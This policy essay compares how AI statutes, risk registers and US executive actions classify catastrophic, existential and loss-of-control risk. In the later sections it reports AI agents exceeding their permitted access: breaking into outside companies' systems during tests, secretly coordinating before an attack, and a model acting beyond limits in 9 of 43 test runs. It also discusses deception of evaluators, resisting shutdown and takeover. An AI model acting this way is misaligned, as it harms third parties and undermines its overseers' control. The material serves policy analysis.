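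Break-ins by AI systems under test in summer 2026 gave the wording of these definitions practical importance. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, was seeking to add language on containing models in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under California law, a break-in that injures nobody would not be a loss-of-control incident, though it might qualify as deception if the model had misled its developer. The July bill would cover such a break-in on all but the narrowest reading.

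Requiring reports of harmless escapes makes sense for the same reason that aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. If a dangerous disposition first appears in minor incidents, a regulator who hears only about injuries will learn of it only after someone has been hurt. But officials may receive so many trivial reports that they miss the serious ones, and a developer who must report every escape has less reason to look hard for them. A better definition of "loss of control" would help more with the first problem than with the second.

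### Four events under each definition

Four events illustrate the differences. In the first, a group makes a toxin using expert, non-public help from a frontier model and kills 55 people. The second is the series of three linked attacks, each of which kills 30 people and seriously injures no one else. In the third, a model copies itself from its developer's computers to a rented server, and engineers delete the copy the next day before it harms anyone. In the fourth, a model evades its developer's control and kills everyone.

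Most of the definitions concern risks, so each entry shows how the law would classify a foreseeable risk of the event, or the event itself if the law has a term for it.

| Event | California SB 53 (New York and Illinois are similar) | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act | 2022 US Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 deaths from an AI-aided toxin | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm, if 55 deaths are "mass casualties" | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | No label |
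| Three linked attacks, 30 deaths in each | Catastrophic risk only if they are one incident | Probably critical harm | Catastrophic risk only if they are one incident | Systemic risk | No label |
| A model copies itself out and harms nobody | No label, unless it deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Safety incident, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Critical safety incident | Systemic risk, but not a "serious incident" | No label |
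| Extinction | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | Existential risk |

SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, listed the "escape" of a model's weights as an example under its own term for incidents, so it would have treated the self-copying model more strictly than the law that replaced it. The EU's entries for the toxin and the copying are based on the AI Act's recitals and concern the type of risk, not the number of victims. For events, the Act uses the term "serious incident", which requires harm, but one death is enough.

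Extinction and the 55 deaths receive the same label under every text in the table except the 2022 Act, which does not cover the 55 deaths.

Using the same label for mass-casualty and extinction risks isn't necessarily a mistake. A minimum level of harm determines which risks a developer must address, and extinction is far above any minimum a legislature would choose. A low minimum also helps, because a developer that waits for evidence that a model could kill millions may miss evidence that it could kill 60. But the definition gives developers no reason to treat extinction risk differently. A developer that studied toxins carefully and did very little work on AI takeover could truthfully say it had assessed catastrophic risk.

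The words "foreseeable and material" make it more likely that developers will cover smaller disasters but leave out extinction. A developer can use familiar evidence, such as test scores, uplift studies and past crimes, to show that a model might help someone poison 55 people. But a developer who thinks extinction is science fiction can conclude that the risk is neither foreseeable nor material, while one who thinks it is likely would conclude the opposite. The statute doesn't resolve that disagreement, and each developer makes the first judgement for itself.

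One provision of FRONTIER does depend on the size of a disaster. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors to check whether a model's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines this as mitigation that ensures the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. An assessor who followed that definition could not treat 55 deaths and extinction as equal. The definition does not explain how to estimate the probability of either outcome, or how to weigh a chance of extinction against benefits such as faster drug discovery.

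Laws differ in how they treat a takeover in which nobody dies. If AI systems gained lasting power through lawful purchases and persuasion, there might never be 51 casualties, a theft or $1 billion in lost property. The outcome could be an existential catastrophe as Bostrom or Ord uses the term, but it would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It would not be existential under the 2022 Act either, since people would still be alive. FRONTIER would probably require a report when the developer first lost control of the system, and the EU's reference to harm to "society as a whole" is broad enough to include the takeover itself.

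Legislators could replace the single label with a scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. An AI system that could help kill 55 people could then be assigned a different level from one that could help kill everyone. The proposal doesn't define the levels, but would give the agencies six months to publish them.

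## How much weight extinction gets against a smaller disaster

FRONTIER's July text would require assessors to weigh the magnitude of a catastrophe, so they would need some idea of how much worse extinction is than a disaster that some people survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit posed a version of this question in 1984, comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone would rank them in that order. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

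Measured in deaths, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is much greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill 82 million more. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater. He thought the second was greater, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity could still have a long future, which extinction would rule out.

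### How people answer Parfit's question

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put the question to 1,251 British participants, randomly divided into five groups. The control group ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 per cent to make recovery seem more plausible. Of the 257 people in this group, the 213 who gave the expected ranking were then asked whether the difference between the first two outcomes or the last two was greater. Fifty of them (23 per cent) chose the last two. Those two outcomes differ by the deaths of 20 per cent of humanity, compared with 1 per cent in Parfit's version, so his wording might have produced an even smaller minority.

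The other groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers made both changes to draw attention away from human suffering and death. Another version added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction. The last described a future without war, crime or depression if humanity survived. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking judged the second difference greater.

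| Version | British participants | American participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

Every increase was statistically significant except the American one for sterility. The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences.

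The evidence for neglect is weaker than it looks. Participants who read "please remember to consider the long-term consequences" may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, about half of the British group and most of the American group chose the first difference. The near-perfect future had the largest effect, which suggests that the disagreement is partly about what the future will be like. People who expect it to be about as good as the present have less reason to agree with Parfit than people who expect it to be nearly perfect.

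Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the control version, which gave no prompting, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking agreed with Parfit. A government advised mainly by such people will hear a view of extinction that most of the public doesn't initially hold.

### Counting only deaths

Parfit's question is difficult because his two wars kill nearly the same number of people. Most of the disasters that AI laws describe are far smaller, and for those a count of deaths settles a good deal. The expected toll of a disaster is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Extinction would kill 82,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths:

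8,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 82,000

Extinction therefore has the larger expected death toll unless the epidemic is more than 82,000 times as likely. The table gives the break-even point for smaller disasters of different sizes, each with a 1 per cent chance in a given period.

| Deaths in the smaller disaster | Extinction kills how many times as many? | Chance of extinction at which the expected tolls are equal |
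| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 82,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |
| 10 million | 820 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 1 billion | 8.2 | 1 in 820 |
| 8.1 billion (99 per cent of people) | 1.01 | 1 in 101 |

These figures leave out future generations, so someone who thinks that unborn people don't matter can accept every row. In the last row, extinction is only about 1 per cent worse than the smaller disaster when measured by deaths. Anyone who thinks the gap is much wider needs a reason other than the number of deaths, such as the loss of humanity's future.

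A government choosing between spending on extinction and on a smaller disaster should consider how far a given sum would lower the probability of each, not just which has the larger expected toll. A few million dollars spent on screening orders for synthetic DNA might prevent an epidemic, while the same money spent on a poorly understood danger might achieve nothing. The expected toll also includes only deaths, so it is zero for a takeover that kills nobody.

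### What an ordinary cost-benefit test would pay for

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate what spending on prevention could achieve. They argue that the cost-benefit test governments already use for things like road safety would justify spending far more, even if it gave no weight to future generations. They apply the test to the United States and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

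They start from Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 per cent in a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, which is at least five-ninths of the world's population. An average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

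Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI. They also estimate that it would lower the chance of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. No study supports the 0.1-point estimate. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

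The remaining premise is the value of a life. American agencies infer this from how much people will pay, or how much extra pay they demand, for small changes in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figures range from about $7 million to $16.5 million per life. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and receives the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7 per cent a year:

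0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million people × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $650 billion

With their rounding, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Both figures exceed the cost. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

In the cautious version, the package would still pay for itself if it achieved two-thirds of the expected cut in risk, but not if it achieved only half. Some parts are much easier to justify than the whole. On the same figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the pandemic measures would pass the test even if they only helped against pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19, which by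 one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A government worried only about mass-casualty scenarios would therefore have reason to pay for much of the package.

Shulman and Thornley's treatment of AI is harder to defend. They count all of Ord's 10 per cent estimate of existential catastrophe from AI as a chance that at least 5 billion people die, but such a catastrophe could include a permanent takeover that leaves people alive. If half of that risk came from takeovers without mass death, the total for the century would fall from 17 per cent to about 12 per cent. The total doesn't enter the final sum directly, but a smaller danger means the package can prevent less harm. Their costs are also for things such as research and equipment. A halt to frontier development would cost far more, and this calculation doesn't show that it would be worth it.

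Shulman and Thornley also ask what a government would do differently if it gave great weight to future generations. At first, they think, not much. Both kinds of government would fund AI safety and pandemic defences, and later spending would achieve less because the measures overlap. But there are some differences:

- A government concerned about the distant future would build refuges where a small group could survive and later restart civilisation. Refuges would save too few living people to pass the ordinary test.
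- It would give nuclear war a lower priority relative to AI. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent.
- It would accept much heavier costs for small reductions in risk, such as paying researchers to stay away from technologies that are only slightly dangerous.

### Forecasts of catastrophe, extinction and epidemics

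All these sums depend on probabilities that nobody can measure directly. In late 2022, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting or with strong records at it) spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reports the results. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent.

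Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Among superforecasters, three-quarters put it at 1 per cent or less. These forecasts are four years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

In 2025 the institute published forecasts of human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert in biology or biosecurity put the current chance at 0.3 per cent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, but only to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also put safeguards on models and screened DNA orders. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached it in 2025.

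Expected deaths per year give a rough comparison of the two sets of forecasts. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, amounts to about 400,000 expected deaths a year. A 1.5 per cent annual chance of an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people amounts to 1,500. But the epidemic forecast also includes larger epidemics, and if the epidemics it covers killed 27 million people on average, the two expected tolls would be about equal. An official who considered only the smallest epidemic that counts would badly underestimate the mass-casualty risk.

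### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use extinction forecasts at all. Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable theory. Astronomers, for example, extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would be catastrophic. Nothing similar to AI-caused extinction has happened, and there is no reliable theory of how AI will develop or how well people will control it. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which explains why their estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

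A forecaster's good track record in other areas doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports anything below 1 per cent. Under one standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take around a hundred million predictions to show with confidence that the other is better. Someone who rates one-in-a-million dangers at 1 per cent could therefore keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety work, which would push the estimates up.

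An error that large could reverse the comparison with epidemics, although the factor of 82,000 leaves a lot of room for smaller errors. If the true chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is one in a million, the expected toll over the rest of the century is about 8,200 deaths. Epidemics that kill 100,000 people, with a 0.3 per cent chance each year, have an expected toll of about 22,000 over the same period.

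Shulman and Thornley anticipate doubts about their estimates, and reply that the estimates needn't be accurate because it is often enough that the risks exceed some low value. This is a good reply for cheap measures. AI safety research costing $10 billion needs only a small effect to be worth the money, and much of it would be useful even if extinction were very unlikely. The reply is much less convincing for burdensome restrictions, which might be justified at a 10 per cent risk but not at 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to these restrictions, arguing that a government needs a justification it can explain to the people whose freedom it limits. They still want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

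Their conclusion that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk goes further than this argument allows. It is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, so it needs its own evidence. If nobody can estimate the risk, a government can't infer that it is low.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that even the smallest chance of eternal reward should outweigh every earthly loss. Bostrom has estimated that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation. A government that accepted this calculation could justify almost any sacrifice for almost any reduction in risk, however speculative. Shulman and Thornley agree that this reasoning goes too far for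 a democracy.

Counting only people alive today limits the problem, because the same one-in-a-billion reduction would then save about eight lives in expectation. That would justify some effort, but not severe damage to an economy. The comparison with Pascal also doesn't apply to a risk of 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260, since people insure their houses against less likely events. Anyone who dismisses extinction from AI as a Pascalian worry first has to show that its probability is tiny, and because the forecasts are unreliable, that is as hard to show as the opposite.

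### What voters would support

Even a sound calculation has to win political support. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), American participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction within a century was 5 per cent, but their median answer for how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority was 30 per cent. In China the figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

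The researchers tried to change people's priorities and failed. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half about a risk to a city of a million people, to make the scale of extinction more vivid. The median probability at which extinction would deserve top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but people were no more inclined to put extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other concerns. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value also had no effect on priorities, and it lowered the median estimate of extinction's likelihood from 12 to 5 per cent.

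Apparent support for preventing extinction depends on the question asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport. The median American wanted the world to spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risks. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, little more than 0.1 per cent of American national income. Respondents didn't have to pay the amount they named, so the 11 per cent is poor evidence of what people would pay in tax, but it does suggest that they wouldn't object to a modest programme.

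Shulman and Thornley accept that policy is limited by what present voters will support. They propose that people who care about the distant future try to persuade others, and that governments then spend as much on protecting it as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

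### How official risk registers treat total loss

Most officials who plan for emergencies never calculate the expected toll of extinction. In Britain they use the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. For each of the 95 risks and linked scenarios in the current edition, experts describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or within two years if it would be deliberate. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plot the scores on a grid.

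The impact score takes in seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these bands for deaths:

| Impact score | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 9–40 |
| 3 | 41–200 |
| 4 | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 |

The 2026 edition appears to use the same bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" score, the middle of the scale, still means up to 200 deaths.

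The upper limit of each band is about five times that of the one before, except for the last band, which has no upper limit. A disaster that kills 1,001 people in Britain therefore gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 350,000 or everyone in the country. If officials kept adding bands at the same rate, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11.

The likelihood score also reduces the weight given to extinction. If the median AI expert's 3 per cent is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of extinction in any five years is about 0.19 per cent, just inside the lowest likelihood band (below 0.2 per cent). The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of that and falls in the same band. Extinction from AI might not be scored at all, because the experts who write the scenarios could exclude it at the start as a highly unlikely extreme.

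The British government's risk register has no scenario in which humanity loses control of its future to AI. The government classes the "evolving impact" of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method without the register's five-point scores. Officials then consider how AI might worsen the emergencies on the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This works well for misuse, where AI makes a familiar disaster more likely, but not for an AI takeover, which isn't a worse version of a familiar disaster.

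It makes sense for a register to work this way, because the people who use it have to arrange hospital beds, generators and drinking water, and many of the same preparations help whatever caused the emergency. Nobody can plan a response to an event with no survivors, so the register's omission of extinction is weak evidence that ministers ignore the subject. The method is misleading when someone uses the grid to decide how much to spend on prevention, because preventing extinction is worth far more than preventing 1,001 deaths.

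In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress ordered an assessment of both global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate expert estimates of likelihood and consequences. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The assessment therefore begins far above the point where the British scale stops distinguishing one disaster from another. Its longer time frame also suits dangers that are unlikely in any given five years. But giving extinction its own category doesn't make the AI estimate any more reliable, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to draw on, as there is for asteroid impacts.

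## United States priorities in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can demonstrate an AI takeover in advance, so an estimate like RAND's is of little use to a government that acts only on demonstrable dangers. The Trump administration began close to that position in 2025. It moved away from it in spring 2026, when Anthropic built a model that was alarmingly good at finding software flaws, and again in September, after AI agents from three companies broke into outside systems without permission.

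### "Demonstrable risks" and the race with China

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Donald Trump told senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports the same hands-off approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House described a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", primarily against China.

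The Commerce Department gave CAISI its mandate between those two documents, in June 2025. The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" was still on NIST's page for the renamed CAISSI in late November 2026. The three risks it names (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) are all fields in which people might misuse a model. But they are only examples, and which other risks qualify depends on the meaning of "demonstrable", which the mandate leaves open. It could mean that the harm, or something like it, must already have happened, or that a test result is enough. Under the second reading, an experiment in which a model disables its monitoring counts as much as one in which a model helps a novice grow bacteria.

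Much of the rest of the mandate concerns commerce and rivalry. CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in government for testing. It works through voluntary agreements, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and helps to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. One of its tasks, looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, comes close to testing for loss of control. Testers have to learn what a model does when nobody seems to be watching, which people worried about misaligned goals also want to know. But the mandate sets this task only for foreign systems, alongside "malign foreign influence", so the concern appears to be what a hostile state might plant in a model, not what training might produce by accident.

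AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, which might one day let them find a hidden goal, but the plan supported this work because a system is hard to use in defence if nobody can predict its behaviour. The plan also encouraged open-source AI. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a government that expected one of the next few models to escape human control would be unlikely to encourage developers to release them. Takeover was therefore probably not one of the government's main concerns.

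### The executive order of June 2026

AI models' growing ability to hack changed the administration's approach. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from public use, as the first model to trigger panic, because it could find security flaws with extraordinary speed and precision. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it. That month, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first.

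Trump walked away from a draft executive order in May and signed a milder version on 2 June. The draft would have asked for 90 days of early access to the most capable models, and the final order asks for no more than 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The text of Executive Order 14409, printed as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure in four steps:

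1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic espionage and protects military networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian ones) develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had 60 days, until 1 August.
2. These agencies choose a threshold on the benchmark. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models have reached it. The order calls such a model a "covered frontier model".
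3. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait considerably longer.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, but only part of the scheme is voluntary. Developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, objected in the same article that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Developers learn their results only "as appropriate". A developer can still refuse to hand over a model, but the government had stronger tools, such as the export controls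 the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models later in June.

Under the order, a "covered frontier model" is one that is very good at hacking. The order does not mention biology, chemical weapons or loss of control, so it would give the NSA no reason to designate a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws. This gap may be small for general-purpose models, whose skills have tended to improve together, but it is wider for specialised biology models, which can be dangerous without being able to hack.

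The order also moved the decisive judgement away from CAISI, the civilian testing body, which it doesn't name. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) noted that the final version, unlike the draft, routes the Commerce Department's role through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute. The NSA is a sensible judge of cyber skill, since its staff attack and defend computer systems. Secrecy is defensible too, because a published benchmark could show attackers which models to use and developers which questions to train for. But these arguments don't make the NSA an obvious judge of whether a model is aligned with its developer's intentions.

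Most of the other provisions protect networks. Several were due within 30 days, by 2 July, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They include a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and share repairs, and help for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. When the White House announced the resulting coordination group in July, officials were worried that "bad actors" would use AI against banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Their concern is close to the midwinter cyberattack scenario, although the order doesn't mention deaths.

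Giving defenders a head start makes sense if the danger is a human attacker who will eventually get the same model or a similar one. It makes less sense if the danger is the model itself, because early sharing puts a possibly misaligned system on more organisations' computers sooner. The order's section on crime has a similar limit. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, but by the end of July AI agents had done so without anyone intending it.

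### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In the summer and early autumn, several companies and one government body disclosed incidents in which an AI agent reached real systems that it had no permission to enter or affect.

| Whose model | When | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Agents running inside the company attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Disclosed on 30 July (three incidents) and 9 September (one more) | Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests |
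| Anthropic, under test by Britain's AI Security Institute | Disclosed on 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations |
| Meta | Disclosed in early August | Muse Spark 1.1 breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test |

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Meta case and noted that Meta was the third major developer to make such a disclosure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that OpenAI's agents had been secretly communicating and cooperating before the attack on Hugging Face.

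The incidents differ in how much they reveal about the models. In the four that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet. Claude may therefore have thought it was attacking simulated targets, but Anthropic did not rely on this explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the British test there was no connection error, since the testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

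It is harder to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further incidents as serious as the four. But most of those records came from settings where a model may have had no chance to reach an outside system, so the four incidents can't be turned into a rate. The British institute ran its test 43 times, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of the runs, or 21 per cent. The model was doing a hacking exercise with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, though it is uncomfortable for anyone who runs such tests.

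All these incidents were losses of control in the broad sense, but none came near the narrow sense that Bengio and colleagues use. They happened while companies or testers were using the models internally. The June order gives the government access shortly before a developer shares a finished model, which would have been too late for any of these incidents.

### How officials responded

On 4 August White House officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other firms to discuss the framework for government review of new models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the meeting to the incidents, in which models "seemingly went rogue". The timing is weak evidence of a link, because Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June, before any of the incidents became public, and had set a deadline of 1 August. Officials would have needed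 such a meeting anyway.

The White House decided not to publish the framework, so the public cannot tell from it whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only the companies that might take part would know the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan's headline, and members of Congress demanded urgent action on the incidents.

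A commentary in Semafor defended the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use was to give the government early notice of new offensive and defensive cyber skills. It also argued that no company or agency can address the worst fear about AI, that humanity could lose control of it, because safety testing relies on lessons from past mistakes. The commentary is right that no test can show that a future system will never take over, but tests can still reveal warning signs. People discovered several of the summer's incidents by examining test records, and developers learned from them with far less harm than a catastrophe would have caused.

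### The White House accord of 29 September

By September the fear of losing control had reached the White House through the companies themselves. Technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development or risking a loss of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories committed each company to four layers of control:

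- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that any problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

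The accord goes further than CAISI's mandate and the June order, neither of which contains the word "alignment", meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It also covers training, when a model is still inside the company. Its clause on unintended hacking applies even without a malicious user, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that clause with the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

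The wording is still narrow. According to webindia123, companies monitor capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which are the three fields in CAISI's mandate. On a literal reading, companies would check whether a model's goals could make it dangerous in those fields. A company could decide that the accord didn't require it to check whether a model deceived its evaluators, resisted being switched off or gradually gained influence by lawful means, although these behaviours would raise concerns about alignment.

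A more serious weakness of the audits is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company with undemanding controls could therefore pass every year. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually give auditors firmer criteria, but the accord itself sets no maximum level of risk.

Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord does state that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's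 chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

A voluntary pact has some advantages. Companies can apply it at once, while a statute might take years, and board committees and outside auditors are familiar ways of making directors answer for a firm's problems. How well it works depends on whether managers act on what they learn. Basu also relays a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own line to the safety staff might have heard those warnings, but the accord gives it no specific power to stop a project beyond what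 the board already has.

Anthropic used stronger language in its leaked share prospectus, where it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so the phrase is modest evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. It does show that a signatory was willing to name existential risk in a formal document, though the accord's four layers of control don't mention it.

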